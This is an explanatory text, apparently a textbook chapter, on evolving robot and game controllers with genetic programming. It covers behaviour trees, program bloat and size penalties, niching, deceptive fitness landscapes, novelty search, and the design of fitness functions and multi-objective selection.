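A controller trained on one obstacle failed on the others, so a single controller for the whole course needs several behaviours and a way to select among them. Vacher and colleagues evolved 500 graphs alongside 1,000 MAPLE controllers, which the graphs could incorporate. They compared tournament selection with lexicase selection, which puts the obstacles in random order, keeps the candidates that did best or nearly best on the first, then filters those by their scores on the second, and so on. Near-best candidates are kept because scores here almost never tie exactly. Lexicase selection can choose a controller that excels at the stairs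 and fails elsewhere as a parent, although that controller would lose most tournaments on total score. Graphs evolved with lexicase selection did significantly better on the full set of obstacles than graphs evolved with tournament selection or MAPLE controllers evolved with either method.

This is good evidence that the graphs are better than plain MAPLE, but weaker evidence that programs are better than neural networks. Vacher and colleagues designed the obstacles so that MAPLE could learn each one, without requiring the same for SAC, which also wasn't designed for multiple tasks. The sensors also include an identifier for the current obstacle, so a graph can select the climbing behaviour without having to recognise a wall.

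### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree is a form of controller that came from video games and that people also write by hand. Its tips are conditions and actions, and its branching points come from a small fixed set. An invented example for a robot arm:

```
Fallback
├── Is the green cube in the bowl?
└── Sequence
    ├── Pick up the green cube
    └── Put it in the bowl
```

Styrud and colleagues, whose programming tool uses trees of this kind, describe how the trees run. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick enters at the top and passes down. Each node that receives it returns success, failure or "running". A Sequence tries its children from left to right and fails as soon as one fails. A Fallback tries them in the same order but stops at the first success. In the example, the robot does nothing if the cube is already in the bowl. If somebody takes the cube out, the condition fails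 at the next tick and the robot goes to fetch it.

The tree needs little memory because it checks the state of the world again on each tick. An action that takes several seconds returns "running" until it has finished. Crossover and mutation work as they did for the ant, since every branch returns one of the same three values and can therefore go anywhere in the tree.

Most work on evolving behaviour trees has used video games. Styrud and colleagues cite several studies in which evolved trees outperformed hand-made ones, but note that the search usually needs constraints to be efficient. Their tool forbids two identical tips side by side and a Sequence directly under another Sequence, since both are redundant. Among nodes with the same parent, conditions must come before actions. The user can also lock parts of the tree so that evolution can't change them, and the search starts from a tree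 made by a planning program. These rules make the search faster and the trees tidier, but a constraint that suits one task can exclude the solution to another.

In one study, 60 people programmed a simulated arm on a mobile base to do jobs such as stacking cubes and setting a table. A good tree for such a job has about 15 nodes. People did better with the tool's full assistant than without it, and better than the assistant did alone. The assistant combines GP with a planner, a language model and a numerical optimiser, so the improvement can't be attributed to evolution alone.

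### Ordering a robot's tasks

Adami and colleagues left even less of the program to evolution. Their mobile robot has more joints than it needs for most jobs. Placing a hand at a given position and angle takes six numbers, and each arm has seven joints, so the robot can do something else with the spare freedom, such as keeping its joints away from their limits. If two tasks conflict, the one with higher priority wins. The control rule for two tasks is

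q̇ = q̇₁ + (I − J₁⁺J₁) q̇₂

Here q̇₁ and q̇₂ are the joint speeds for each task alone, and J₁ describes how joint speeds affect the first task. The expression in brackets removes any part of the second movement that would disturb the first task.

An individual is an ordered list of tasks, each with its own settings and an on/off switch. Mutation changes the order, a setting or a switch, and crossover combines two lists. A task that is switched off keeps its settings, so it can work again if a later mutation switches it back on. The order stays fixed once the list is on the robot, and the list has no memory of its own.

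Evolution put avoiding obstacles first, reaching the target second, keeping the arm easy to move third, and staying away from joint limits last. With the mobile base alone, where only the first two tasks matter, evolution found the order in two or three generations. The full order matches the one experts set by hand, but finding it isn't a demanding test of the search, because four tasks have only 24 possible orders. Adding up to four useless tasks, such as driving in circles, made the test harder, but evolution still rejected them every time.

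On the physical robot, the lists worked without further training, including when a person walked nearby. The robot reacted more slowly than in simulation because its sensor readings were noisy and delayed. It also backed much further away from obstacles than necessary, because the lists included no means of planning a route around them.

### Searching for game characters without evolution

Programs can also be found without evolution. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs to control characters in 14 simple games. They give three reasons for not using GP. In many of the games, a random population may score zero throughout, so selection would have no score differences to act on. Crossover and mutation would keep producing the redundant expressions they wanted to exclude.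 They also wanted programs that a game designer could edit, which bloat makes harder.

Instead, they listed all programs up to a given size, shortest first, and tested them. Dozens of rules removed redundant forms, such as a double "not". A second method had a language model draft the outline of a program and used the exhaustive search to fill in the gaps. Each method had 20 minutes per game. A program's score was its worst result over 5 to 50 randomly generated levels, which makes it hard for a program to score well through one lucky starting position.

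Plain search tested an average of about two million programs per game on a laptop. With plain search's score in each game set to 1, the language model alone averaged 0.76 and the combined method 1.23. Gumin and colleagues also trained neural networks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard reinforcement learning method, for an average of 140 minutes per game. The networks had a higher average than the combined method, mainly because of very large scores in two games. The combined method did better in ten games, PPO in three, and they tied in one.

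The choice of score probably helped the programs, because the search selected them directly for their worst result. In one game the PPO network scored 595 at worst but 3,031 on average.

### Can people read the result?

The list that Adami and colleagues evolved supports the claim that people can read what GP produces. They could explain that avoiding obstacles came first, even when the user had asked only for precision and speed, because the evaluator always added a large penalty for a collision. They could also explain that evolution had switched off the joint-limit task because it contributed nothing to the score. But they could not tell from the list that the robot would back too far away from obstacles, which became clear when they ran the controller.

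The same is true of a navigation program that Gumin and colleagues print in full. Search produced it with a language model's help, so it is not an evolved program, but it is about as readable as a controller gets. In words:

```
if the way ahead is clear for more than 1.25 units,
or the way to the goal is clear for over half the distance:
    head for the goal
otherwise:
    go in the direction with the highest product of
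      - how far the way is clear
      - how closely it points at the goal
      - how closely it points to the right of the goal
```

This program clearly favours open directions that lead roughly towards the goal, with a preference for the right, but it is much harder to tell which mazes will defeat it. Gumin and colleagues found by testing that it gets out of narrow dead ends but may stay trapped in wide ones. Their only explanation is that the escapes appear to come from the preference for open directions. The path also depends on how fast the character can turn, which is a property of the game and is not in the program.

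In larger controllers, some parts are easier to read than others. Vacher and colleagues call the decision flow of their best graph fully interpretable, meaning a person can follow which behaviour takes over and when. But each behaviour is a set of linear programs that may combine logarithms, tangents and remainders to produce a torque. Single functions can also mislead a reader. Wilson and colleagues found programs in which a function that looks like a calculation on the screen only produced a constant, because its results fell outside the permitted range.

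Wolff's walking programs were even harder to understand. They could grow to 1,024 instructions, and each instruction could change any of 26 working registers that other instructions depended on. Wolff describes the gait from pictures of the robot and graphs of its feet, not from the code. Wolff and Wahde had every instruction that moved the robot's knees, but they could offer only "a possible reason" why it hardly bent them.

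## Program growth and stalled search

Bloat, in which programs grow without scoring better, can slow or stop a search even when the fitness function describes the task correctly. A search can also stall because the population has filled with near-copies of one program, or because the changes that raise the score don't lead to a solution.

### Code that does nothing

Much of the code in a bloated program consists of introns, like the instructions without effect in Wolff's walking programs. Trees can contain them too, as in this version of the spinning ant:

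```
IF-FOOD-AHEAD
├── MOVE
└── IF-FOOD-AHEAD
    ├── (any branch at all)
    └── RIGHT
```

The inner test runs only when the outer test has just found no food. Nothing changes in between, so the inner test always gives the same result and the branch in brackets never runs. That branch could hold 500 primitives and the ant would still score 11. Other introns run but have no effect, such as adding s3 − s3 to a motor speed. LEFT followed by RIGHT leaves the ant facing the same way but uses two of its 400 steps, which can reduce the food it collects, so it is not an intron.

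Researchers have several explanations for why this code builds up, and more than one can be true of the same run. One is that introns protect a program from crossover. If a tree has 20 nodes (a node is one occurrence of a primitive) and all of them matter, every cut lands in working code. With another 180 nodes of introns, only one cut in ten does. Most changes to a good program's working code make it worse, so the padded program has more children that are as good as itself.

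Another explanation for program growth is that harmless swaps add more code than they remove, on average. A swap is harmless if the branch it removes lies inside an intron, so that branch can be no larger than the intron. The incoming branch can be any size, because it will never run.

Long programs also outnumber short ones for any given behaviour. Langdon and Poli sampled ant programs at random and studied neutral networks, which link programs with the same score. The density of these networks grew roughly in proportion to program length, while the density of perfect ants changed only slowly. A search that drifts among equally good programs will mostly move towards longer ones, which Langdon and Poli regard as part of the cause of bloat.

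### An equation for growth

Subtree crossover doesn't change the average program size by itself, because one child gains what the other loses. In the ant example, parents of 3 and 8 nodes produced children of 8 and 3. Keeping only one child, picked at random, gives the same average in the long run if the computer picks cutting points the same way in both parents. Any expected change in average size must then come from selection.

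Take N programs with sizes l and scores f, and write l̄ and f̄ for the averages. Under fitness-proportionate selection, a program with score f supplies a fraction f / (N × f̄) of the parents. Weighting each size by that fraction gives the expected size of a parent, which is the average of l × f divided by f̄. Subtracting the present average size leaves

expected change in mean size = (mean of l × f − l̄ × f̄) / f̄ = cov(l, f) / f̄

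The covariance, cov(l, f), is positive when larger programs tend to score higher. Four programs from the ant example can serve as a tiny population:

| Program | Nodes (l) | Score (f) | l × f | Share of parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVE alone | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7% |
| Spinning ant (parent A) | 3 | 11 | 33 | 24% |
| Circling ant (parent B) | 8 | 7 | 56 | 16% |
| Gap-crossing ant (child 1) | 8 | 24 | 192 | 53% |

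The average size is 5, the average score is 11.25, and the average of size times score (l × f) is 71. The covariance is therefore 71 − 5 × 11.25 = 14.75, and dividing it by the average score of 11.25 gives an expected growth of 1.31 nodes. The next generation should average about 6.3 nodes, though any single generation may differ by chance.

That growth isn't bloat, because the gap-crossing ant's extra nodes raise its score. The equation applies equally to useful and useless growth. Bloat begins when the best score has stopped rising but the covariance between size and score is still positive. Crossover helps keep it positive by constantly producing very short programs, such as child 2 in the ant example, which had three nodes and scored 0. If the shortest programs keep scoring poorly, size and score stay correlated even when a program of 200 nodes does no better than one of 20.

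### Limits and penalties

The simplest remedy is to limit program size or depth, as Koza did with a depth limit of 15 for ants. This takes little computation and limits the harm from growth, but the pressure to grow remains, so programs may fill whatever space the limit allows. A limit set too low excludes good programs. The perfect ant from Koza's run has 13 nodes, so a limit of 12 nodes would have ruled it out. Small problems may not need a limit. For example, the GP system that Langdon used for ants that had to follow the trail in order did not restrict size or depth.

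A size penalty, also called parsimony pressure, subtracts something from the score for each node. Its effect depends heavily on the rate, as the same ants show when the perfect ant joins them for comparison:

| Program | Nodes | Food eaten | Less 1 per node | Less 3 per node | Less 5 per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVE alone | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Spinning ant | 3 | 11 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Circling ant | 8 | 7 | −1 | −17 | −33 |
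| Gap-crossing ant | 8 | 24 | 16 | 0 | −16 |
| Perfect ant | 13 | 89 | 76 | 50 | 24 |

With a penalty of 1 point per node, the order at the top doesn't change. At 3 points, the spinning ant beats the gap-crossing ant, and if the population has no perfect ant yet, the spinning ant is the only one with a positive score. At 5 points, MOVE beats everything except the perfect ant, only because no program can be shorter.

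The penalty harms the intermediate programs that lead to the perfect ant. The search reached the perfect ant through the gap-crossing ant, and a penalty of 3 points per node gives the gap-crossing ant the same score as MOVE. A designer who checked only the finished solution would miss this problem, because the perfect ant ranks first at every rate in the table.

One can also recalculate the rate in every generation. The size equation predicts no growth if size and adjusted score have zero covariance. If the adjusted score is f − c × l^k, where k sets how steeply the penalty rises with size, this requires

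c = cov(l, f) / cov(l, l^k)

HeuristicLab includes code that computes c this way. With k = 1, the denominator is the variance of the sizes, which is 9.5 for the original four ants, so c is about 1.55. The circling ant's adjusted score is then −5.4. A negative score can't serve as a share of the parents, but adding 6 to all four scores fixes this without changing any covariance. The expected average size in the next generation falls from 6.3 to exactly 5.

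This gives good control over size, but holding the average at 5 nodes is a mistake if the solution needs 13. Neither the formula nor the size equation can distinguish useful growth from bloat, so the designer still has to decide how large programs should be.

The third option is to make size a second objective and keep every program that no other program beats on both size and score. Of the four ants, only the circling ant is eliminated, because the spinning ant is smaller and scores more. The other three average 4 nodes. This option requires no choice of rate, but MOVE can never be eliminated, because no program can be smaller and no other single-node program eats anything. Without a rule against duplicates, copies of MOVE can take up much of the population.

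### A population of near-copies

Bloat makes many children behave exactly like their parents. Strong selection reduces variety more directly. Suppose that one program in a population of 1,000 is better than all the others, and that the computer only copies parents, with no crossover or mutation. If the best program starts with a share q of the population, applying the earlier formula for tournaments of size k once per generation gives it an expected share after t generations of roughly

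1 − (1 − q)^(k^t)

With k = 7, the single best program grows to about 5% of the population after two generations, 29% after three and 91% after four. With k = 2, it needs 11 generations to reach 87%, and it has a fair chance of missing every tournament in the first generation and vanishing. Crossover and mutation slow the takeover in a real run, because many of the best program's children are worse than it is. But if the takeover happens in under ten generations of a run of about 50, like Koza's, crossover and mutation act on the descendants of one early success for most of the run.

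A run has converged prematurely when its population settles on an early success that can't develop into a solution. In a genetic algorithm on fixed-length strings, crossover between two identical parents can only produce copies of them. Crossover between two identical trees can still produce children that differ from their parents, because the cuts may fall in different places, but the children only rearrange material that the population already has.

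Counting distinct programs can hide the problem. Doucette (2010), in *Novelty-Based Fitness Measures in Genetic Programming*, describes one ant program that turns left four times and then moves forward, and another that moves forward and then turns right eight times. The code is quite different, but both ants end up one cell ahead, facing the way they started. A population could contain a thousand different programs of this sort that all behave the same way.

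Niching methods limit how widely one kind of individual can spread. A common version divides each individual's score by the size of its group of similar individuals. Ten near-copies that each score 24 then get 2.4 apiece, so a lone ant of another type with a score of 7 beats them. Other versions split the population into groups that breed separately.

Parker, O'Connor and Asaro (2026), in *Niching Agents in The Core*, used separate groups to evolve pilots for Xpilot, a two-dimensional space combat game. The controllers are bit strings, so the method is a genetic algorithm rather than GP, although the strings work a little like programs. Each string holds 12 loops of eight 10-bit instructions, and the pilot jumps between loops according to its speed, direction and how near it is to walls, enemies and bullets. An instruction sets whether to fire, how likely the ship is to thrust, and how far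 to turn towards or away from something.

When one pilot shoots another, the victim returns 32 frames later with a controller made by crossing its own with the killer's. This takes the place of a fitness function. A pilot's kills count only after it has survived for three seconds, which favours pilots that stay alive. Parker and colleagues divided 120 pilots into four groups of 30 and confined each group to one quarter of the map for 72 hours. Two quarters had fewer obstacles than the others. For comparison, they also evolved pilots that could reappear anywhere on the map.

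Teams of 16 then fought each other, with ten 12-hour matches for each pairing. Parker and colleagues report that the confined pilots did better than those that had evolved on the whole map. Adaptation to their own terrain may not be the main reason, because pilots from the two sparser quarters won both at home and in more crowded quarters against pilots that had evolved there. Parker and colleagues suggest that open space let pilots evolve to fight instead of avoiding walls, which would help them anywhere.

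The study therefore supports separate breeding as a way to get better fighters, but gives little evidence that niching prevents premature convergence, because Parker and colleagues counted kills and did not measure how varied the pilots were. The ten repetitions covered only the matches, so luck during the 72 hours of evolution could also have favoured some groups.

### Why the ant problem is hard

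Variety helps little if the score favours the wrong programs along the way. A standard picture of this is the fitness landscape, a map on which every possible program has a place and its score is the height of the ground there. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) compares a population to hikers who look for a country's highest mountain but can see only the ground near them. Walking uphill is enough on a smooth landscape with a single peak, but a rugged landscape has many peaks, and a hiker who only climbs may end up on a low one.

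In GP, a program's neighbors are the programs that one crossover or mutation can produce from it. In the ant problem, neighbors' scores differ widely. Of the two mutations of the gap-crossing ant described earlier, one lowered its score to 8 and the other raised it to 89. Evolutionary methods don't solve the problem much more efficiently than random search, which is a poor result for a task with five primitives.

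Langdon and Poli looked for the cause in the program fragments that solutions contain. According to a long-standing account of genetic algorithms, selection first spreads small fragments with above-average scores, and crossover then joins them into larger ones. One can check whether a problem allows this by averaging the scores of all programs of a given length that contain a particular fragment. For the simplest perfect ants, they found that fragments had to be large before this average rose above that of ordinary programs. In some cases, no set of small above-average fragments could be combined into a solution.

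The circling ant, for example, contains code that looks to the right for food and turns back if there is none. The perfect ant uses the same code. But the circling ant scores 7, while the spinning ant, which lacks it, scores 11, so selection between the two removes code that the solution needs.

A score that leads the search away from the solution in this way is deceptive. The fitness function describes the task correctly, since an ant that eats all 89 pieces of food has done what the designer asked, but its ranking of unfinished ants is misleading. Doucette describes a common case, in which ants leave the trail to eat food they pass. These ants can score well, but small changes rarely turn them into ants that eat everything. Langdon and Poli (2002) argued that genetic algorithm researchers had long understood deception as a barrier, while GP researchers had paid it too little attention.

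### Selecting for new behaviour

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) go further and argue that most ambitious goals are deceptive. The stepping stones to a goal often don't resemble it, so a score based on closeness to the goal doesn't reward them. They think niching and similar remedies help only up to a point because these still depend on the same misleading score.

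Some of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like and building on each other's results. Users have found pictures of cars, faces and butterflies, but the immediate ancestors of those pictures mostly look like something else. When researchers set the finished pictures as targets for the same algorithm, it could not evolve them effectively again. The result is suggestive, but people made every choice on Picbreeder, and they can recognise promising shapes that no simple score would pick out.

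Lehman and Stanley's definition of deception also makes the argument look stronger than it is. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score fails to solve it in a reasonable time. Deception therefore stops such searches by definition, and the claim that needs testing is that ignoring the score works better.

Their alternative, novelty search, selects programs for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends its trial, and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. A program's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

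novelty(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, n₁) + … + dist(x, n_k))

The neighbours n₁ to n_k come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviours that were new when they appeared. If k is 3 and the nearest end points are 1, 2 and 3 squares away, the novelty is 2. If they are 8, 10 and 12 squares away, it is 10. Novelty replaces the fitness score, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already been. The experimenter still uses the goal, but only to determine when a program has succeeded.

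Novelty search might help in a maze where the goal lies just behind a wall and the only way round is at the far end. When robots are scored on closeness to the goal, one that drives up to the wall and stops two squares from the goal gets a high score. A robot that sets off towards the gap and ends its trial further away scores less, although it is nearer to solving the maze. Under novelty search, stopping at the wall gets a low score once a few robots have done it.

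The first experiments with novelty search used neuroevolution. In a deceptive maze, it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, compared with 3 of 40 for selection by closeness to the goal. On a simulated two-legged walker, the networks it found travelled 4.04 m on average, compared with 2.88 m for networks selected for distance.

For their GP experiments, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 random mazes with shortest routes of 10 to 100 steps. The programs could move, turn left or right, test for a wall directly ahead and test whether the goal lay roughly in front. Each robot had 200 steps. Populations of 500 programs evolved for up to 600 generations, with ten runs per maze under each of three selection rules. The rules chose parents by closeness to the goal, by novelty of the end point, or at random. The random rule tests whether novelty search is just a complicated form of random search.

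Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than either of the other methods and gained more from extra generations. Its performance fell as the mazes got harder, and when the shortest route was longer than 80 steps, no method succeeded reliably on more than a few mazes. The experiment is convincing for moderately difficult mazes, but mazes suit novelty search well. A closed maze has a limited number of places to end up, and the goal is one of them, so a search that keeps reaching new places has a good chance of reaching the goal. Without an outer wall, a robot could keep scoring as novel by driving further away.

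The evidence on ant trails conflicts. *Efficiently Evolving Programs Through The Search For Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) reports that GP with novelty search outperformed ordinary GP on a deceptive maze and the artificial ant. It also produced smaller trees in every variation tested, without a size penalty. A plausible reason is that a child that behaves exactly like its parent scores low on novelty, so introns offer less protection.

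Doucette got the opposite result on the Santa Fe trail. He described each ant's behaviour by the order in which it ate the food, and ran each of four scoring rules 500 times with 1,000 programs over 50 generations. Selection by food eaten produced the best ants. Its average was 7% higher than a combined food and novelty rule's, and 10% and 13% higher than the averages for two versions of pure novelty search. None of the rules produced a perfect ant, so novelty search might still have produced one first in longer runs.

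The description of behaviour may be part of the cause. If two ants eat the same food in the same order, except that one picks up an extra piece at the start, the lists describing them differ at nearly every place. They count as very different although they do almost the same thing. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search depends on a good choice of description, so it still relies on the designer's knowledge of the task.

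Doucette also tested the best ants on 100 new trails with similar features. Scores fell the most for the ants selected for food, by 31% on average, compared with 21% for those from the better version of novelty search. He concludes that novelty may make solutions less brittle. But the novelty ants started with lower scores, and on the new trails they still scored slightly lower than the ants selected for food. Lehman and Stanley (2011) list Doucette's work among the successes of novelty search with GP, but Doucette himself concludes that novelty may not be useful when a good ordinary score is available.

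Novelty search does worst where there are endless ways to be different and nearly all of them are useless. In *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*, Jundt and Helmuth (2019) tried it on program synthesis, where GP writes general-purpose software functions, and had very little success. Combining it with lexicase selection, the test-by-test filter that Vacher and colleagues also used, significantly outperformed either method alone. Doucette's simpler mixture, an average of food eaten and novelty, did worse than food alone on the original trail and no better on the new ones.

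## How fitness functions steer behaviour

Unlike novelty search, most methods for evolving controllers include the goal in the score, and the results depend heavily on how they do so. A trial can produce thousands of sensor readings, motor commands and positions, which the evaluator has to reduce to a single number. Typically, it calculates a score at every time step from quantities such as speed or distance to a target, adds these up over the trial, and then combines the totals from several trials.

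The way a fitness function combines scores from several trials can change which program wins. Suppose program A scores 10 in four trials and 0 in a fifth, while program B scores 7 in all five. A has the higher average, 8 against 7. But if only the lowest score counts, B wins by 7 to 0. *Evolution of a Subsumption Architecture Neurocontroller* evolves neural networks and scores each controller by its lowest result from five trials.

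### Seven kinds of score

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys the scores that researchers had used, mostly in work with real robots, and sorts them into seven classes by how much the designer has to know about the solution beforehand. Each example in this table is a possible score for the same invented task, in which a wheeled robot has to reach a lamp.

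| Class | Built-in knowledge | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Giving the same motor commands as a human driver for the same sensor readings |
| Behavioural | High | Driving forward while the front light sensors have the brightest readings |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | At first, driving without collisions; later, approaching the lamp as well |
| Tailored | Moderate | Reaching the lamp, plus time spent facing it |
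| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Reaching the lamp, first in an empty room and later among walls |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Reaching the lamp before a rival robot that can push it away |
| Aggregate | Very low | Reaching the lamp by any means |

The ordering is based on the distinction between how a robot acts and what it accomplishes. To evolve obstacle avoidance, for instance, a designer might give points for turning whenever the front sensors detect something close. Nelson and colleagues point out that robots selected this way learn to turn when their front sensors respond, which is narrower than learning to avoid collisions. A robot that stopped and reversed would earn no points, even if it never touched a wall.

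Designers can build assumptions into a fitness function without noticing. For example, rewarding an agent for getting closer to a lamp builds in the assumption that closer is always better, which is false in deceptive mazes like those used to test novelty search.

By these definitions, the food count for the artificial ant is an aggregate score, and Pilat and Oppacher's rule for the Khepera is a behavioural one. The Xpilot pilots evolved under competitive selection. These classes cover only the score, but designers also build in knowledge when they choose the sensors, the training environment, the starting conditions and, in GP, the primitive set.

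### Something to select on

An aggregate score doesn't prescribe how an agent does its task, but a search that relies on one often fails to get started. Suppose a robot has to find objects and carry them to a nest, and its score is the number of objects in the nest at the end. The programs in a random first generation can't navigate, recognise an object or find the nest. They all score zero, so selection is no better than choosing parents at random. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem.

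Its severity depends on how often a random program earns anything. If a fraction p of random programs score above zero, a first generation of N programs contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If one random program in 500 scores, a random initial population of 500 has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. If only one in 100,000 scores, the chance falls to 0.5%. The ant problem doesn't have this difficulty, because even an ant whose program is just MOVE eats three pieces of food.

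*Evolving complex robot behaviors* (Lee, 1999) describes a case from Stefano Nolfi's work in which a robot had to grasp objects and deposit them. When the score counted only objects that the robot had grasped and deposited correctly, every early controller scored zero and the behaviour did not evolve. It did evolve once the score also rewarded recognising objects and picking them up, though Lee notes that such a score takes great effort to define.

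Detailed scores have the opposite weakness. They let selection distinguish between weak controllers from the start, but Nelson and colleagues argue that, for complex behaviour, such scores mainly optimise a strategy the designer already had in mind. The most complex behaviours they found, as of 2008, combined three or four basic skills, and three of the four examples they cite used scores with relatively little built-in knowledge. By contrast, many experiments on simple homing and obstacle avoidance used elaborate scores that pushed evolution towards a known solution.

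Four examples are too few to settle the matter. According to the survey, researchers have probably not published most of their failures, so it likely misses many aggregate scores that never got a search started. As a compromise, Nelson and colleagues suggest using a tailored score until some programs can do the task badly, then switching to success or failure alone, with members of the population competing against each other.

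### When the weights pick the winner

Behavioural and tailored scores were by far the most common in the survey, and they usually combine several terms. Suppose a designer wants a small wheeled robot to patrol a walled arena, and scores it with

score = V − t × D + w × C

Here V is the average speed of the wheels in either direction, from 0 to 1. D is the average difference between the two wheel speeds, which is 0 when the robot drives straight and 2 when the wheels turn at full speed in opposite directions. C is the clearance, from 0 against a wall to 1 in the middle of the arena. The designer chooses the weights t and w. Four invented programs behave like this:

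| Program | V | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols the arena | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Stands still in the middle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spins in the middle | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pushes against a wall with its wheels slipping | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Their scores under four choices of weights are:

| Weights | Patrol | Stand still | Spin | Push | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1, w = 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Patrol |
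| t = 1, w = 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Stand still |
| t = 1, w = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | Push |
| t = 0, w = 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Spin |

Changing one weight in the first row can make any of the three useless programs score best. When t is 1, the patrol wins only if w is between 0.8 and 1.2. The designer can't calculate this range before the run because it depends on the score of a good patrol, which hasn't evolved yet.

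Tuning the weights also can't supply a term that is missing. Imagine a fifth program that drives round the middle of the arena in a wide circle, with V = 1, D = 0.2 and C = 0.8. It is faster than the patrol, just as straight and further from the walls, so it beats the patrol for any positive weights. Nothing in the formula rewards covering ground. Lee did include this when evolving an exploring robot. The evaluator divided the arena into squares and used the penalty

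a × (1 − P) + b × (1 − A)

where P is the proportion of squares visited, A is the average speed, and lower is better. The robot itself had no information about its location. The evaluator could use measurements that the controller never received.

Another option is to multiply the terms. *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* (2020) scores neural networks by adding up, over the trial,

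V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − I)

where Δv is the difference in wheel speeds on a scale from 0 to 1, and I is high when the sensors perceive an obstacle. If the invented programs keep to their average values throughout, with C in place of 1 − I, the patrol scores about 0.27 per step. Standing still, spinning and pushing all score 0, and there are no weights to tune. But the wide circle still wins, with about 0.55. Multiplication also brings back some of the bootstrap problem, because a program that drives fast and straight along a wall can score the same zero as one that never moves.

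*Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (2007) used a simpler fitness function for its neural networks, based only on speed and straightness. A trial ended as soon as the robot hit something, and the robot stopped earning points. This favoured robots that avoided obstacles, although the function had no term for them.

### Pleasure and pain on a real robot

In *Genetic Programming Controlling a Miniature Robot*, Nordin and Banzhaf (1995) used a sum of this kind to evolve obstacle avoidance on a physical Khepera. The pain was the total of the proximity readings. With pain alone, a robot could score very well by standing still or spinning in the open, so they added pleasure for going straight and fast. Pilat and Oppacher's rule for the simulated Khepera has the same two parts, and its weight of 10 determines how close to obstacles a robot can drive before the pain outweighs the pleasure.

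A robot that parks with nothing in range scores 0, while one that drives straight with both wheels at speed 5 earns 100 points for motion. Driving therefore scores higher than parking in the open as long as the sensor readings add up to less than 100. If motion had a weight of 1, the limit would be 10, and parking would score higher in many more places.

Each program in a tournament took over wherever the last one had left the robot, so a program's descendants were likely to survive only if they could cope with many situations. The evolved program kept working when somebody moved the obstacles, or lifted the robot and put it down in a completely different environment. Nordin and Banzhaf also evolved wall following with their later memory-based scheme, both in simulation and on the robot.

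A physical robot that evolves without constant supervision can only use a score based on what it can measure. The Khepera can measure its motor speeds and read its sensors, but it cannot measure how much of a room it has covered. This limit favours behavioural scores, which suit obstacle avoidance because the right action depends mostly on what is near the robot at that moment. Behavioural scores are harder to write for tasks where the benefit of a good action comes much later.

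### Four measures for an aircraft

*Design of Autonomous Navigation Controllers for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Gregory Barlow's 2004 master's thesis, applied GP to a task in which the right weights are far from obvious. The evolved programs had to find a radar transmitter, fly to it efficiently and circle it. The simulated area was a square with sides of 100 nautical miles. The aircraft started at a random point on the southern edge, and the radar could be anywhere. The sensor gave the direction of the incoming signal relative to the aircraft's heading, with realistic errors.

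Barlow used four separate measures: normalised distance, circling distance, level time and turn cost. The first two concern reaching the radar and staying near it, and the other two concern how steadily the aircraft flies. Normalising a distance usually means dividing it by the starting distance, which makes a flight from 80 miles away comparable with one from 20.

A weighted sum would have to set how much, for example, a mile of distance counts against a minute of level flight. Barlow's multi-objective GP instead treats the four measures as separate objectives. This extends the last section's method, which kept every program unbeaten on both size and score. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The table shows four invented flights with simplified versions of Barlow's measures. Lower values are better for every measure except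 level time.

| Flight | Distance to radar (share of starting distance) | Circling distance (miles) | Level time (minutes) | Turn cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct route, tight circles | 0.3 | 2 | 35 | 0.4 |
| B: direct route, wide and gentle circles | 0.3 | 5 | 40 | 0.1 |
| C: wandering route, wide circles | 0.6 | 6 | 30 | 0.3 |
| D: straight off in the wrong direction | 1.5 | 90 | 60 | 0 |

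B dominates C because it is better on all four measures. A stays closer to the radar than B but turns harder, so neither dominates the other. Pareto selection favours the programs that no other program dominates, which are called the Pareto front. In a common version, the computer sets the front aside, finds the next front among the remaining programs, and repeats this until every program has a rank. Programs with better ranks are more likely to become parents. A and B can both breed, and crossover may combine the direct route with either way of circling.

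D is also on the Pareto front, even though it never gets near the radar, because no other flight is as level or turns as little. Pareto selection can't reject it without some further rule, because the method doesn't rank the measures by importance. To judge the results, Barlow chose baseline values that represented a minimally successful controller. A weighted sum requires the designer to decide what counts as good enough before the run, whereas Barlow made that decision when judging the results.

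Adding fitness measures weakens selection. If m measures were unrelated and had no ties, the chance that one random program beats another on all of them would be 1 in 2^m, or 1 in 16 for four measures. With many measures, most of the population ends up on the Pareto front, which leaves little basis for selecting one program over another.

### Starting with an easier radar

Barlow's radars transmitted either continuously or intermittently, and were either stationary or mobile. In one set of experiments, Barlow evolved controllers for each type of radar directly from a random population. In the other, Barlow first evolved seed populations against the easiest type, a stationary radar that transmits continuously, and then continued evolving them against harder types, sometimes in several stages.

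Both approaches produced acceptable controllers, but Barlow reports that staged evolution "vastly increased the success rate". Staged runs that ended with the most complex radar, which moved and transmitted intermittently, produced controllers that could handle every radar type.

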